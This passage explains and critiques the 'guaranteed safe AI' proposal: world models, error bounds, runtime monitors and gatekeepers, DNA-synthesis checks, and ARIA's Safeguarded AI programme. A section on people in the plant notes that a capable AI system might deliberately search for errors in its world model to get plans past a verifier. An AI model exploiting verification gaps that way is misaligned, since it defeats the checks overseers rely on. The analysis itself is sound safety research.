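Dalrymple and colleagues write that a world model can include its own uncertainty, either as probabilities or as a list of possibilities. This is their answer to the objection that the world is too complicated to model accurately enough.

*Bayesian* methods keep many candidate models and give each a probability based on the data. Suppose the engineer considers two models of the braking car, with decelerations of 5 and 3 m/s², and her data make the first 98 per cent probable. If the car brakes 42 m from the wall, it stops in time in the first model and hits the wall in the second, so the calculated probability of a collision is 2 per cent. If it brakes 67 m from the wall, it stops in time in both models.

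Calculating these probabilities exactly usually takes too much computation for realistic sets of models. Neural networks can approximate them, and Dalrymple and colleagues expect the error to shrink as training continues. But further training only brings the approximation closer to the correct probabilities for the models being considered. If the engineer's models all describe dry roads, the calculated risk on a wet road can approach zero no matter how long she trains the network.

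In the other approach, the world model allows a set of behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the specification must hold for every one of them. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest this for modelling people, because they doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and accurate.

The price is caution. Suppose a pedestrian stands 1 m from a car's lane and may step towards it at any moment, at up to 2 m/s. She can reach the lane in t = 0.5 seconds. Ignoring the car's length, there is no collision if the car is close enough to pass before she arrives (d ≤ v·t) or far enough away to stop (d ≥ v²/2a). These two ranges cover every distance only if

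v ≤ 2·a·t

On a dry road, where a is 5 m/s², the limit is 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. A car verified against this model would have to slow to 18 km/h for every pedestrian standing that close. Human drivers go faster because they expect people not to step out. An engineer can build this expectation into the world model, but then the model is no longer an over-approximation.

A footnote in the proposal shows how to discount a guarantee for model error. If the world model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a plan proved safe for n steps should be safe in reality with a probability of at least

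(1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε = 1 per cent and 100 steps, the formula gives 37 per cent. It requires that ε still holds at each step when the model has been right at all earlier steps. A fault that occurs exactly once in every run of 100 steps, at a random step, violates this requirement. Its probability at any given step is 1 per cent, but the probability of a run without it is zero. The engineer must also supply ε, which, like the disturbance δ in the neural abstractions, is an input that the verifier cannot check.

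Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that accurate models must be possible if the danger is real. In many of the scenarios that worry them, an AI system carries out complicated plans very reliably, which it could do only if it predicted the world well. However, a model that is good enough for planning may not be good enough for a safety proof. A planner needs only one course of action that works and can correct mistakes on the way, whereas a safety proof needs a limit on what can happen in every permitted case. The world model of the robot arm with the open bag of sweets was good enough to prevent most spills, but it had no error bound on which to base a proof.

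Their last answer is that every strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that may be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Testing also depends on such beliefs, for instance that the inputs the system meets in use will be similar to those it was tested on. Writing the assumptions down is therefore worthwhile, as it was for the braking car, but they may still be false.

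The proposal also includes checks during use. A monitor looks for signs that the world model is inaccurate, and a simpler backup system takes over if it finds any. The developer can also limit each certificate to a short period, after which the system must be certified again or shut down. The monitor is compatible with the guarantee because it tests the assumptions about the plant on which the guarantee depends. Some critics disagree, arguing that a system with a real guarantee would need no monitor. The monitor has the same limits here as in the water tank and wet road examples.

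### Predicting harm or restricting outputs

Critics doubt that anyone can give such guarantees about the physical world at all. They cite the lander that brought the Perseverance rover to Mars in 2021. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to rule out certain faults in the lander's software, but they had no proof that it would land safely. The critics also note that, despite years of investment, no one has proved that self-driving cars will not crash.

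The two sides have argued most concretely about DNA synthesis machines. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* gives the example of an AI system that verifies, for any given DNA sequence, that the risk of harmful use is below a conservative limit. The system's world model would have to describe how molecular structure relates to disease.

Critics reply that predicting what a new virus does to a person would require simulating the whole body over years. A human body has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of a single, unusually simple cell. A simulation of the body would also have to start from detailed measurements of it.

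Defenders answer that a safety check could reject any sequence encoding a protein that might help a virus enter a human cell, without predicting the course of an illness. This is an over-approximation, so it would also reject some useful gene therapies. It covers only one kind of harm, and it still relies on a model of how proteins bind to cells. If that model is a trained network, it needs an error bound like any other surrogate.

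They also propose a much simpler check, in which a biosafety board approves a list of sequences and the machine makes only those. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves mention building machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens as a near-term task that needs no complex world model.

| What the machine checks | What the proof needs a model of | What the proof leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the sequence could cause harm | Human biology, and how people might use the product | Any harm that the specification omits |
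| Whether its proteins could help a virus enter a cell | Protein binding | All other kinds of harm |
| Whether it is on the approved list | The machine itself | Whether the list is right |

The critics' argument about simulating a body is strong against the first check but does not apply to the third. The approved list is close to Level 5 because the claim covers only what the machine produces, not what happens afterwards. A board now answers the biological question instead of a verifier, and research on new sequences has to wait for its approval.

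### Realistic videos with the wrong physics

Another criticism concerns world models that learn from video. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* (2026) argues that researchers often mistake realistic pictures for an understanding of physics and causation. It finds that current models predict pixels well but frequently break physical constraints and fail when somebody intervenes in the scene.

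Even a model that predicts images accurately can be wrong about the effect of an action, because two systems can look the same and respond differently. Suppose two cars of the same model cruise at 20 m/s, one with good brakes and the other with worn brakes that slow it by only 3 m/s². Videos of the two cars are identical until somebody brakes, so a network can predict every frame of cruising correctly without any information about the brakes. If it learned from cars with good brakes, it will predict that both cars can brake 42 m from a wall and stop in time. A verifier that relied on this prediction would certify the plan for both cars, and the one with worn brakes would hit the wall.

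Researchers can test for this by keeping the visible scene fixed and varying the hidden physics. In these tests, models that only predict observations have recommended impossible actions and approved unsafe ones. A short test of the brakes would help with the two cars, as would a model that allows for both possibilities, but more realistic images would not. The criticism therefore concerns choosing a world model by its realism. The glucose networks support it, because their errors were too similar to show which ones had the effect of insulin backwards. *From Generative Engines to Actionable Simulators* also uses medicine as its test case, because doctors cannot try out treatments freely and may be unable to reverse an error.

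*RoboProbe* (2026), a benchmark for robot world models, treats physical plausibility as a precondition for using such a model to verify actions. Most earlier benchmarks use a vision-language model or a trained judge to rate whether a video looks physically plausible. These judges are weak on precise geometry, and their ratings do not show where or when a violation occurs. A safety proof needs this information because a video of a robot clearing a person by 2 cm may look very similar to one of a robot hitting her.

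Plausibility is also a weaker requirement than accuracy. A surrogate in which the car decelerates at 6 m/s² breaks no law of physics, so a judge would have no reason to object to it. However, that surrogate produced false assurance in the braking example.

Over longer predictions the errors add up, a problem that *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, lists alongside violations of physical laws and safety constraints. How much a given error matters depends on how often the system meets it. Parmar (2026), in *Safety, Security, and Cognitive Risks in World Models*, defines a model's risk as its average error over the situations that occur in use:

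R = average over (s, a) of D(P(·|s, a), Q(·|s, a))

Here P gives the true probabilities of the next state after action a in state s, Q gives the model's probabilities, and D is the largest difference between the two for any event. Suppose D is 0.001 in ordinary situations and 1 in a rare one that makes up a thousandth of the data. The average of D over the data is about 0.002, which suggests an accurate model. If an AI system steers into the rare situation half the time because the predicted rewards there are high, the average rises to about 0.5, even though the world model is unchanged.

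Parmar describes training methods that guard against this. One divides the states into known and unknown and penalises entering the unknown ones, much as the Jenga robot's filter treated unfamiliar steps as failures. This removes the incentive to explore gaps in the model, but only where the method detects a gap, and the ensemble failed to detect the slippery patch because the patch resembled familiar states.

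### Safeguarded AI moves towards software

The largest public test of the proposal was to be Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) that began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple. The original plan was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical domains under mathematical guarantees. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) reports that nine teams across the UK received funding in April 2025 for the applications part of the programme. In an archived call for that part, in *Safeguarded AI*, ARIA wrote that success would depend on showing that its "gatekeeper", the verifier that stands between the AI system and the world, works in a safety-critical domain.

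ARIA has since cancelled the part of the programme meant to train specialised AI systems. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every leading model of the past year had been more capable than expected, so the necessary skills would probably arrive without the agency's help. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for the cancelled work into software tools for modelling and proof.

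ARIA then turned the applications work towards cybersecurity and dropped a planned second round of funding for systems that combine software with physical processes, though teams from the first round may finish their projects. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page, gives as a reason that AI has advanced faster than projected, which disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper protects the public only from AI systems whose operators use it. Ammann, who also co-wrote the 2024 proposal, now directs the programme, and Dalrymple advises it. In the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that an international agreement to require gatekeepers has become less likely.

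In early December 2026, the programme's application funding centred on eight cybersecurity projects, which share £22 million and test whether AI can help prove that widely used software and hardware are secure. ARIA's programme page and the revised thesis report no demonstration of a verified AI system controlling a physical process. The physical application the page describes in most detail is a project on medicine supply chains. Its team has interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of the supply processes and begun work with industrial partners.

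The revised thesis does mention a physical machine, a manned helicopter used in an earlier programme by the US defence research agency DARPA. Verified software components, including an operating-system kernel called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by security testers while running on the helicopter and other real systems. This is strong evidence that proofs about software can hold in practice, but the proofs about the kernel did not depend on a model of how the helicopter flies.

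A proof about software is a proof about a formal text, so the gap between model and plant is much narrower than for a car. Some gap remains because software runs on physical chips. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting physical properties of the hardware.

ARIA attributes the change to the speed of AI progress and has not concluded that physical systems are too hard to model, so the change does not prove the critics' case. But the programme was set up to test the original plan's central claim, that a gatekeeper can make AI safe in a physical domain, and it has not yet done so. Ammann expects to move on to physical systems as the tools mature, with certificates "relative to a formal model", and the programme is due to end in late 2027.

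### When the plant includes people

A certificate for a general AI system, like one for a racing car, is a proof about a model, and the real world may differ from that model. If the world model overstates the value of some plans, an AI system that searches for plans with a high predicted value will tend to pick those. The effect may be stronger than for the braking controllers, because a capable system could search far more plans and might deliberately look for the model's errors.

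Defenders of the approach would partly remedy this by leaving the AI system as little choice as possible. If the gatekeeper requires a proof that a solution is the only correct one, the system can only submit that solution or decline. Few practical tasks have a unique solution, so a weaker version limits the number of acceptable answers. A ten-bit limit still allows 1,024 answers, and choosing the best of a thousand braking controllers overstated the margin by 3.2 m on average.

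Other features of AI systems have no counterpart in the control cases. The braking car's plant was a fixed function f, which the engineer could measure before she built the controller, but people change their behaviour in response to an AI system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of human drivers who, once used to self-driving cars, become more aggressive around them. An error bound measured in the first year may then be false in the second because of the deployment itself. If the surroundings contain other AI systems, some of them may search for cases that the world model omits.

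Repeated trials are also often impossible. Ivanov and colleagues could run their car 240 times and count the crashes. An AI system that intervenes in the climate has only one climate to act on, so nobody can calibrate its world model on hundreds of earlier attempts. Smaller experiments and historical data can test parts of such a model, but they do not show how the parts behave together at a scale nobody has tried.

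Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and that better theory later reduced the rate to less than 0.4 per cent. This supports their case for models, but engineers could check the theory against the bridges that fell, and no such record can exist for an accident that must never happen even once.

Testing without a model is also limited in what it can show about rare events. In another of their examples, a car that drives a million miles without a failure probably fails less than once per million miles, but a car that failed at exactly that rate would still have a 37 per cent chance of doing so. To support a claim about much rarer events, the developer needs many more miles or a model.

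Other differences favour the proposal. Its proponents can choose where to apply it, and some domains are easier than a hallway with shiny walls. A DNA machine with an approved list has few permitted actions. In a data centre, another of the proposal's examples, the operator owns most of the plant and can rebuild it to match the model, which an engineer cannot do with a patient's body.

Readable models are a second advantage over most of the surrogates in the control cases. If M2's prediction had been a formula in which 0.1 unit of insulin raises blood glucose by 25 mg/dL, any doctor would have seen the mistake. But an auditor is much less likely to notice an omission, such as the reflections missing from the racing car's scanner model.

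### Where the two sides part

Part of the dispute is about the word "guarantee". Critics take it to mean that a physical system will practically never fail, and they are right that no proof can establish this. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* defines it more broadly, to include upper bounds on a probability, always relative to a world model. The control studies have already produced guarantees by this definition. Whether they should be called guarantees depends on how well someone has measured the world model's error, and measurements of a physical plant cannot prove how large that error is.

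Defenders and critics disagree more substantially about whether a world model can be cautious enough to be sound and still permit useful work. Defenders think it can in fields with solid science, such as electricity grids and supply chains, but they exclude chatbots because conversation is too open to model. Critics reply that the most serious threats involve people, who are the hardest part to model. The control cases contain evidence for both views. Allowing for a deceleration anywhere from 5 to 7 m/s² required only a few extra metres for the braking car. But the bound on one simulated robot's error could exceed the distance the robot moves in a step, and the family of methods that includes the Jenga filter, which treated unfamiliar steps as unsafe, sometimes stopped a robot from finishing its task. Neither side has presented the measurements needed to settle the question for grids and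 supply chains.

The two sides also differ on how much AI will help. The critics accept that it will speed up proofs, but they expect it to help little with modelling until it surpasses human experts, which they think will be too late. AI has since advanced faster than either side assumed. ARIA cancelled part of its programme because general AI systems were acquiring the skills it had meant to develop, and Ammann writes that AI agents now produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. Such agents can also draft world models and search for cases that a draft omits.

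As proofs get faster, human review becomes more important because, as Ammann notes, trust then rests on the specifications and assumptions, which people have to examine carefully. An AI system might have suggested to Ivanov and colleagues that laser rays can bounce off shiny surfaces, but somebody would still have had to measure how often they do so in that hallway. AI can help plan such measurements and analyse the results, but it cannot speed up a process such as a clinical trial the way it speeds up a proof.

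Finally, the critics ask how anyone can tell that a certificate belongs to the system they are using. A buyer cannot inspect every circuit of a DNA machine, and someone using an AI system over the internet cannot see which program is running. Defenders propose cryptographic signatures and hardware that reveals tampering, which could show that a program is the one the verifier checked, provided that the hardware matches the model of it. Ammann's thesis lists this problem among those that still need research.
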